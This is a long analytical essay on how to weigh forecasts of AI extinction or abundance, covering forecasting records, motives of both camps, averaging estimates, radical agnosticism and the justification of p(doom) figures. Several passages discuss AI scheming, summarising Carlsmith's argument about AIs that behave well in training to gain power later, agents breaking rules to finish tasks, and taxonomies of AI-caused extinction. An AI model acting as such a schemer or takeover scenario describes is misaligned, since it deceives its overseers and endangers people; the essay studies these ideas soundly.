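AI researchers have a poor forecasting record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Such forecasts are a good reason to add years to any date an AI researcher gives.

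Recent forecasts have more often erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes, including questions on AI's progress in mathematics, which both superforecasters and experts badly underestimated. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest one. Forecasters who had allowed properly for fast progress would not expect to keep revising their dates in the same direction, although a revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was wrong.

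Physicists made a similar mistake about nuclear energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. Anyone who had discounted extreme claims about the atom because earlier ones had failed would have agreed with Rutherford. The physicists of 1942 also had to judge an extreme claim, but they didn't have to rely on the record of earlier ones. They knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate the answer, which nobody can yet do for a superintelligence.

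## Do the style, motives or opposition of the two camps count against their scenarios?

Rutherford was not the only expert to dismiss atomic energy. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer at the end of the Second World War, called the atomic bomb "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and said it would never go off. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But the bomb sounded impossible, because it meant that someone could destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry.

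Many people judge AI scenarios by how they sound. Others ask who is presenting a scenario and what they gain from it, or assume that when two camps disagree this much, the truth must lie between them.

### Science fiction and absurdity

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, dismissed the doomers' arguments as "sci-fi" and said they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking", according to Gulf News. Nielsen, who is worried about AI himself, hears similar complaints from sceptics, who want a detailed, plausible scenario before they take the risk seriously. He finds this understandable. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave such detail when they warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, explaining which materials would split and how the reaction would run away.

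Nielsen gives three reasons why doomers can't easily describe in detail how AI would cause extinction. If a person can describe such a route, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who thinks of a workable way to kill everyone would be wise to keep quiet about it. These reasons explain why nobody has published a detailed plan, but there would also be no such plan if the danger were imaginary. The lack of a plan is therefore weak evidence against the doomers, and it can't be evidence for them.

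Yudkowsky described the psychology of such reactions in two essays in 2007. He uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of treating an event as impossible because it is very unlike anything we have known. The habit usually serves people well. We don't need to investigate a neighbour's claim that his dog speaks French. But it works badly when the world is changing quickly, because many true statements about the future then sound absurd. In 1900 a sensible person might have laughed at the idea of people walking on the moon within 70 years.

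His other essay is about fiction. A screenwriter chooses events because they make a good film, so *The Terminator* is not evidence of what AI systems do. Nobody should fear AI because of the film, or feel safer because it is silly.

Fiction can still distort people's sense of which dangers are likely. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) suggests that people keep discussing artificial general intelligence partly because it is central to films such as *2001* and *Her*. Films need villains and battles, so audiences can picture a hostile robot more easily than the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This is a reason to be suspicious when *AI 2027* describes drones hunting survivors, but not a reason to think people will keep control of AI.

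A listener's training also affects which scenarios sound absurd. Nielsen suspects that many economists find extinction scenarios unconvincing because they have little feeling for how much undiscovered potential the physical world holds, while physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list other obstacles: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between an extinction story and their own lives. These obstacles could lead people to ignore a real danger, but they would make people resist a false warning just as much, so doomers can't treat public disbelief as a sign that they are right.

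### Is it a religion?

Apocalyptic writers in early Judaism and Christianity felt alienated from the world, longed for a new, heavenly one, and expected people to live there in purified bodies. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found the same three features in popular science writing about robotics and AI.

The journalist Sigal Samuel brought the comparison to a wider audience in Vox, writing that much of the excitement about superintelligence "comes down to recycled religious ideas" (quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?*). As Christianity Today quotes her, the basic belief is that life as we know it may soon end, so people should bet everything on something that can save them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also suspected that much of the enthusiasm comes from "misplaced religious impulses".

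The philosopher Émile Torres, a former evangelical Christian and former transhumanist, compares both camps to religion. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres sees the arrival of superintelligence as a version of the Rapture, the AI apocalypse as a version of the final judgment, and the freezing of bodies in the hope of revival as a version of the resurrection. Torres thinks doomers and boosters disagree about timing but share the goal of a civilisation spread across many galaxies.

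The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that this account is polemical and leaves out much of the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to one of the movements Torres criticises, thinks it groups together people with very different expectations. Andreessen expects AI to transform society about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety expect it to either kill everyone or make people immortal. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares the two camps to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. The two camps do share important assumptions, but they are still distinct groups.

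Boosters use the comparison too. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had called himself an "AI safetyist". Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Leading doomers, including Yudkowsky, condemned the attack. Violence by a believer may be a reason to worry about how people spread an idea, but it isn't evidence about whether the idea is true.

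The idea's origin doesn't count against it either. An essay for the Social Science Research Council concludes from the religious parallels that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. That doesn't follow. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of later evidence. An idea's origin matters more when someone cites people's belief in it as evidence that it's true. If people would expect an AI apocalypse even if AI were safe, because they miss the religion they grew up with, then their expectation shouldn't persuade anyone else, but we would still need to assess their arguments about training and instrumental convergence.

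Philosophers had a similar argument about progress. Moynihan recounts in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* how Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was illegitimate because it was Christian prophecy in disguise. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people developed the idea of progress partly because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. He thought they went wrong when they stretched the idea to answer questions that religion had taught them to ask, such as what history is for.

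Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with AI. Medieval theologians worried about a God with unlimited power whose actions need not suit human ideas of goodness, much like a paperclip maximiser. He treats such echoes as a reason for care, not as a refutation. He also notes that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends it and leaves nobody behind. A world full of paperclips has no last judgment and saves nobody, so the religious comparison fits the boosters' paradise better than the doomers' worst case.

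The comparison with religion is more useful for asking how people hold their beliefs. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski calls fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0" and complains that no experiment can test it, according to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). Researchers can now test parts of it, such as whether AI agents break rules to finish a task. But no such test could change the belief of a doomer who treats one agent's attack as proof of danger and another agent's good behaviour as proof that it is hiding its goals.

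The same can happen to people who expect AI to be a normal technology, if they explain away every surprising advance. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Samuel compares the two views to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once. Each view combines assumptions, evidence and values into a single story, so a reader may miss a faulty part. She reports that Yudkowsky has put the chance of a superintelligence killing everyone at 99.5 percent. It would be worth asking anyone that confident what would lower the number.

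### Who profits from the stories?

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that doomers and boosters both describe AI as immensely powerful, which is good publicity for the companies that sell it. In 2021, the historian Lee Vinsel described a similar problem, which he called "criti-hype". He complained that critics of technology often accept a company's boasts and merely add that the results will be terrible. A forecast of mass unemployment would be criti-hype if its author had relied on companies' sales claims about what AI can do.

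*Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial saying that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps tech firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A writer for Flux asks "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggests that companies find it cheaper to warn of a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they already cause. Guerrero-Saade thinks such stories help the leading companies recruit certain kinds of people.

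Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the talk caused the growth and found none. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the talk. The researchers also note that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products, because exaggerating them would invite regulation.

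They also mention a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the company profits from alarm. A company could profit from alarm and still want to silence its staff, because a chief executive's vague warning about the future can be good publicity even when an employee's specific complaint is not.

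Some people have given up jobs or money to issue warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he says he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand. Coxon resigned from Anthropic. These decisions are hard to explain as marketing, but sacrifice is evidence that a person is sincere, not that they are right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their possessions because they wrongly expected Christ to return that October.

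Testimony is less informative when the speaker has an interest in giving it, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much less. Suppose a chief executive would warn of catastrophe 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract staff. The warning should raise a listener's credence in the danger from 10 percent to only about 13 percent. Now suppose a particular employee would resign in alarm 20 percent of the time if the danger were real and 4 percent of the time if it weren't. That resignation should raise the same listener's credence from 10 percent to about 36 percent. In practice the effect should be smaller, because AI companies employ thousands of people and we hear mainly about the few who leave in alarm.

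A listener can check an argument, unlike testimony. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper with Swoboda, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His employer is a good reason to check the paper's claims, but it doesn't make the funding figures wrong. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative about its research, so readers have to rely partly on METR's judgment and on the company's honesty.

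If we ignored everyone with an interest in the outcome, we would have to ignore most boosters too. Nvidia sells more chips if people expect abundance, and Andreessen invests in AI companies. Anthropic can gain from both stories, by promising cures for diseases and by seeming more careful than its rivals. People can also find a motive for almost anyone. Koçak and colleagues catalogued the arguments of podcast guests, one of whom attributed fear of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status to a smarter machine, but someone could just as easily attribute the boosters' confidence to their investments.

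Price warns that people with interests at stake may attack those who bring bad news. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, argued for hours that a launch was too dangerous because the rockets' seals might fail in cold weather. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, which was a complaint about the inconvenience and did not address whether the seals would fail. NASA launched the next day, and all seven crew members died. Price accepts that those engineers knew their rocket far better than AI researchers can know a system that nobody has built.

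### Does the truth lie in the middle?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World* quotes the blogger Freddie deBoer, who complains that the media offer only utopia or apocalypse when "the best bet you can make" is that the world will go on much as before. It adds that if salvation and doom both have tiny probabilities, almost all futures must be neither. That conclusion depends on the assumption that both probabilities are tiny. If each had a 40 percent chance, only 20 percent would be left for all the futures in between, however many we could list.

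Averaging opposed estimates often gives an accurate result. In 1906 visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter, and the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 of their guesses. The median was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Some guesses were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out.

Averaging works when people are estimating the same quantity and make independent errors. Suppose two people each typically miss the weight of an ox by 10 pounds. If their errors are independent, the average of their guesses typically misses by about 7 pounds. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it still misses by 9.7 pounds. Doomers and many boosters believe that AI will soon be extremely capable. If they are wrong about that, they are wrong in the same direction, and averaging their views won't correct the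 error.

Averaging also fails when there are two separate possibilities. If one witness reports seeing a suspect in Lisbon and another reports seeing him in Moscow, the police shouldn't search Germany because it is between them. Extinction and shared abundance may be separate in this way, because they depend on whether people keep control of AI. Other factors, such as slow adoption, could lead to a lasting outcome between the two, but the camps' disagreement isn't evidence for one.

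We can average the camps' probabilities without averaging their outcomes. Someone who equally trusts a doomer who puts the chance of extinction at 21 percent and a sceptic who puts it at 1 percent might settle on 11 percent. That person still expects humanity either to survive or to go extinct, and is unsure which.

Even then, the middle can be hard to find. After the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate in 2023, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12 percent and the worried group's was 20 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent. Another way to find the midpoint is to convert the estimates to odds, which are 1 to 832 for the sceptics and 1 to 4 for the worried group. The midpoint in terms of ratios is about 1 to 58, which is 14 times the sceptics' odds and a fourteenth of the worried group's. That is a probability of 1.7 percent, about a sixth of the ordinary average,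 and either figure could reasonably be called the moderate view.

The middle also moves when someone more extreme joins the debate, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. The midpoint between zero and Hubinger's 10 percent is 5 percent, but the midpoint between zero and Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is almost 50 percent.

People tend to prefer middle options. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which people choosing between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. When another group was also offered a $470 camera, 57 percent chose the $240 one and only 22 percent the cheapest. Choosing the middle camera can be sensible because it balances price against quality, but picking the middle option is a bad way to settle a question of fact. This preference may help explain why a 10 percent chance of extinction can sound moderate next to Yudkowsky's number.

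The best argument for a position between the two camps is that both exaggerate. *(M)ending the World* suggests that experts may overstate their beliefs in public to move policy toward their own views. If both camps do this by similar amounts, their true beliefs are closer together than their public statements. But the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey had no audience to persuade, and half of them still gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

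Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This disagreement should make both camps less confident, but it is not a reason to expect a moderate outcome.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics object that extinction scenarios may draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. If these critics are right, people might reasonably spend less time on the scenarios, but that would not make them less likely to come true.

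In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim through three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

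The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control group. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
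| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, without consistently making them less concerned about present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of that experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

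Years of news coverage could have a different effect from five headlines. Participants can also rate two dangers nine out of ten, whereas a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether extinction stories affect funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

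Swoboda and colleagues give examples from American politics of institutions acting on present harms while people were talking about extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. We can't know what politicians would have done without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data might help people an AI system would otherwise treat unfairly, but do little to stop a superintelligence from taking control.

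## Can a range of outcomes without precedent be bounded?

Estimating how likely AI is to end humanity, or to make everyone rich, makes sense only if people can foresee something about what very capable AI will do. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that they can. He argued in 2023 that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", without radical technological change, and that AI was about to end that period (Cowen 2023). When the printing press appeared, nobody had any real idea what it would lead to. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of AI any better.

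### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

Cowen calls his position "radical agnosticism", by which he means that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He considers extinction by AI a distant possibility, but he thinks the same of any other future a person might imagine, so he isn't impressed when someone shows that extinction is possible. He also thinks that long discussion misleads people. Because destruction is easier to carry out and to describe than creation, someone who reasons about the future from scratch grows more pessimistic the longer they continue. He still supports research on alignment and has funded some.

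Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. As a counterexample, he imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what the aliens would do.

Alexander considered three ways to improve the argument. The first is that few things have ever threatened humanity, but the strength of this point depends on which past cases resemble AI. The second is that extinction is only one of a great many possibilities. The third is that a claim without proof has no chance of being true. Alexander compares this to doctors saying, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied this, so there was no evidence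 against it either.

Cowen's remark about pessimism suggests a stronger version than any of these. If clever people could build a persuasive case for doom whether or not AI was dangerous, the existence of such a case is little evidence of danger. This is a sensible warning about long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't establish what credence we should have started with. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33 percent and complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 5 percent or 1 percent.

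Cowen is right that any one detailed story about AI is unlikely to come true, but many different courses of events could end in extinction or mass unemployment.

Cowen has also made narrow forecasts. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk in which he said that AI would raise annual growth only from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent because of human bottlenecks, and that it would change jobs radically without causing mass unemployment. It is hard to see how he could know this if nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology. He might answer that these are short-term forecasts, which he thinks people can make, though imperfectly.

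Some people who worry about AI have foreseen part of its course too. When Cowen challenged them in 2026 to make predictions investors could use, the newsletter Slow Boring replied that such people had mostly given its writer optimistic advice about share prices. He had followed one tip, to buy Nvidia, and made money. Foreseeing that AI companies would grow is much easier than foreseeing whether humanity will survive, but a radical agnostic would not expect anyone to manage even that.

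Cowen also anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He replied that staying on the ground is not an option, because the calm period is ending whatever people decide about AI. His reply is about what to do, so a person could accept it and still agree with Alexander that the chance of extinction is 33 percent.

### The counting problem

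The idea that extinction is only one possibility among many depends on how we count the possibilities. If we know nothing about the starship, we might give every outcome an equal share of the probability. With only two outcomes, "the aliens kill everyone" and "they don't", extinction gets 50 percent. Alexander's list is longer. The aliens could be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium and leave. If there are 100 outcomes and only one is deadly, extinction gets 1 percent. A more inventive person could list 200 outcomes and cut that to 0.5 percent, even though the aliens are equally dangerous however long the list is.

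The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to each possible outcome. It works for dice because we know that the six faces of a die are alike in every way that affects how it lands, but we have no comparable knowledge about possible futures.

Even a complete list of outcomes doesn't tell us how likely each one is. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every way in which AI could kill all or almost all humans into five categories. In one, nobody intends to kill. In the others, the intention belongs to a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, or the AI itself. The categories cover every case because there either is an intention to kill or there isn't. If we treated the five categories as equally likely, the chance that such a disaster was unintentional would be one fifth, but it would be half if we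 used only two categories, intentional and unintentional. The paper avoids this problem by assigning no probabilities.

Forecasts of growth have the same weakness. A forecaster might know only that the world economy will take between 1 and 35 years to double once AI is widespread. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance that the economy doubles within two years is about 3 percent. The same range can be expressed as a growth rate, from one thirty-fifth of a doubling per year to one doubling per year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance is about 51 percent. Both assumptions express the same ignorance, but the probability of explosive growth depends on which one the forecaster chooses.

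Alexander rejects equal shares for the starship, but he proposes his own rule for total ignorance. If someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", and we have no idea what either word means, he thinks we should say 50 percent. This again gives equal shares to a list with two entries. If we then learn only that greeblic things are either brightly or dully greeblic, bloxors could be brightly greeblic, dully greeblic or neither. We are as ignorant about each of these as we were about the original question, but we can't give all three 50 percent.

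The difficulty is more obvious with AI, because extinction, survival without power, and shared abundance exclude one another. A person who gave each a 50 percent probability would have a total of 150 percent. To choose which one should get 50 percent, that person would have to know something about them, and so would no longer be totally ignorant.

Alexander's rule makes more sense as a demand that people show their reasons. He says that anyone who gives a number other than 50 percent is relying on some information and should produce it. That is a fair demand to make of Cowen, but someone who answers 50 percent about AI should explain that number too. Alexander doesn't get his own 33 percent from the rule. He says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot.

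### Counting the possible goals of an AI

Some arguments for doom also depend on counting. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses the danger of "schemers", AIs that behave well in training only to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, from proving theorems to making paperclips, because good behaviour in training would help with all of them. An AI that behaves well because it wants what its trainers reward must have a fairly specific goal, so there are many more possible schemers than sincere AIs that would score well. We might therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

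Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning gives a false answer to a question we can check. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs from labelled photographs could memorise those photographs and give arbitrary answers about all others. There are vastly more ways to do this than to learn the real difference, because any set of answers about new photographs would do. Counting solutions would therefore lead us to expect trained programs to be useless on new photographs, but they usually do well. Training favours some solutions over others, so the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to which one it finds.

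A defender of counting can reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, and a large share of the possible settings of those numbers may produce simple patterns that work on new cases. If so, someone who counted settings could predict that programs learn to recognise cats. But this reply depends on facts about how training works, which researchers have to discover by experiment, and nobody yet knows enough of them to say what share of the settings would produce a schemer.

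Carlsmith preferred a looser argument that does not rely on equal shares. He argued that there seem to be so many ways for a system to end up as a schemer that the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for advanced systems trained with the usual methods. The argument is a reason not to dismiss scheming, but the 25 percent is his judgement and does not come from the count. An optimist cannot get a probability by counting harmless goals either.

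### Outcomes nobody has listed

Anyone can complete a list of possible futures by adding "something else", which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis. To learn from the attack on Hugging Face using Bayes' rule, we need to judge how probable such an attack was under each hypothesis. We can make a rough guess for the hypothesis that training gives AI systems dangerous, lasting goals, but not for the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has thought of. We can therefore use evidence to judge whether one named outcome is more likely than another, but not to work out their total probability.

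The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, and that children inherit their parents' traits in this way. Modern genetics had not occurred to him, so he never weighed it against his own theory. Stanford calls such ideas unconceived alternatives. His evidence concerns theories, not predictions, but forecasters also fail to think of some possible outcomes.

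Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but didn't ask what form that power would take. Even if their figure was exactly right, they could not have foreseen laptops and game consoles from it. Harford thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. Similarly, a p(doom) could give the right odds of extinction and still leave people unprepared for a different disaster.

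Even careful lists of outcomes leave some out. Critch and Tsimerman use five categories to cover every way AI could kill nearly everyone, but they deliberately omit extinction through falling birth rates, in which AI kills nobody. Humanity could end this way if people came to prefer artificial companions and stopped having children.

Thinking of a new outcome can also change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. The simplest rule would reduce the probability of every old outcome in proportion, so that one twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson showed in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) why this can go wrong. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests something you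 hadn't considered, that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to ordinary friendship, because two friends planning a party would also explain what you saw.

The idea of gradual disempowerment could have that effect on someone who had thought only about sudden takeovers. They might have expected that if people still controlled AI after ten years, people would keep control and share the benefits. Once they consider that people could lose influence slowly, they find ten peaceful years less reassuring, and they lower their probability of shared abundance more than their probability of a sudden takeover.

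A person who can't put a number on the unlisted outcomes can use a range of probabilities instead. Suppose someone would put extinction at 10 percent if they were sure that one of their listed outcomes would happen, but has no idea how many of the unlisted ones would lead to extinction. The lowest figure in the table assumes that none of them would, and the highest assumes that all of them would.

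| Chance that the truth is an unlisted outcome | Lowest chance of extinction | Highest chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 30% | 7% | 37% |
| 50% | 5% | 55% |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures always equals the chance of an unlisted outcome, so someone can give a narrow range only if they are confident that their list is nearly complete. Stanford's history is a reason to doubt that it is. Without some knowledge of the unlisted outcomes, narrowing the range by assuming that most of them would leave people alive repeats the starship argument.

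Ranges can also express uncertainty about the outcomes we do know of. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but warned that a single average is misleading when the estimates behind it differ by factors of ten or a hundred. A 10 percent risk might mean that AI is moderately dangerous. It might instead mean that AI is either almost certain to kill us or almost harmless, and that we think the first is much less likely. Researchers could hope to find out whether AI is deadly or almost harmless, but if it is moderately dangerous, further research might leave the figure at 10 percent.

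### Can anyone justify a p(doom)?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the two leading defenders of the normal technology view, think that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the figures present vague fears as measurements. They republished the essay in October 2026 because p(doom) was driving public debate more than ever, and wrote that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't object to forecasting in general or accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel.

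They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, which are citing past cases, using a theory, or asking for trust in their judgement. Car insurers can cite past cases because they have records of many similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths that AI has caused so far. There are too few to show a good trend, and the extrapolation would probably give a minuscule chance of extinction. But that figure would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

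Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the use of theory with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes can say he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he knows the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Scientists can reason similarly about asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which shows how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger. They have also used data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, people have estimated how much computing a machine would need to match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those estimates shaky, and the estimates have no bearing on whether people would keep control.

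That leaves judgement, which forecasters usually support with their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, and so gives a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times its real chance. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, we would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of seeing the honest forecaster score better. With the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, we would need about a trillion.

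The numbers are so large because the forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. If the second forecaster never went below 10 percent, the same formula would give about 10,000 forecasts with the logarithmic score and a million with the Brier score, which is still more than almost anyone makes. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to err toward higher probabilities, because someone who gives no chance to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which later forecasts can't make up for.

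These are strong reasons not to treat a p(doom) as a measurement. Some people who use such numbers accept part of the criticism. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that the probabilities most people encounter, such as those for rain or the risks of surgery, come from an established procedure, so they will assume that an AI researcher who says 20 percent has one too. He compares this to a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. Listeners may also have no sense of what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent.

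*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the numbers, arguing that people will make claims about the future anyway and that words are vaguer. When 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to common expressions of likelihood, their answers varied widely. The reply also cites the lead-up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when an article in Foreign Policy called an invasion unlikely, one on Al Jazeera ruled it out, and President Biden called it a "distinct possibility". Metaculus's forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that forecasters can draw on many past invasions but no past AI takeovers.

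One of the product manager's examples unintentionally shows why numbers are useful. In it, someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk already adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk today, which is ten times the person's total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that the danger was negligible and that an attack would worry them.

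The same arithmetic sets a minimum for anyone's p(doom). If someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that in a few years they will have good reason to put the probability of extinction at 5 percent, they must put it at 0.5 percent or more today. This calculation requires a guess about what the next few years will reveal, which people can compare with events as they happen, but it doesn't require past cases or a theory of superintelligence.

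The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that they contain little information. In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, she writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Since the estimates contradict one another, most of them must be wrong. But the risk could still be large, and if people were clueless, they would have no basis for preferring the low estimates to the high ones. Véliz nevertheless suspects that the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction below half a percent, are closer to the truth.

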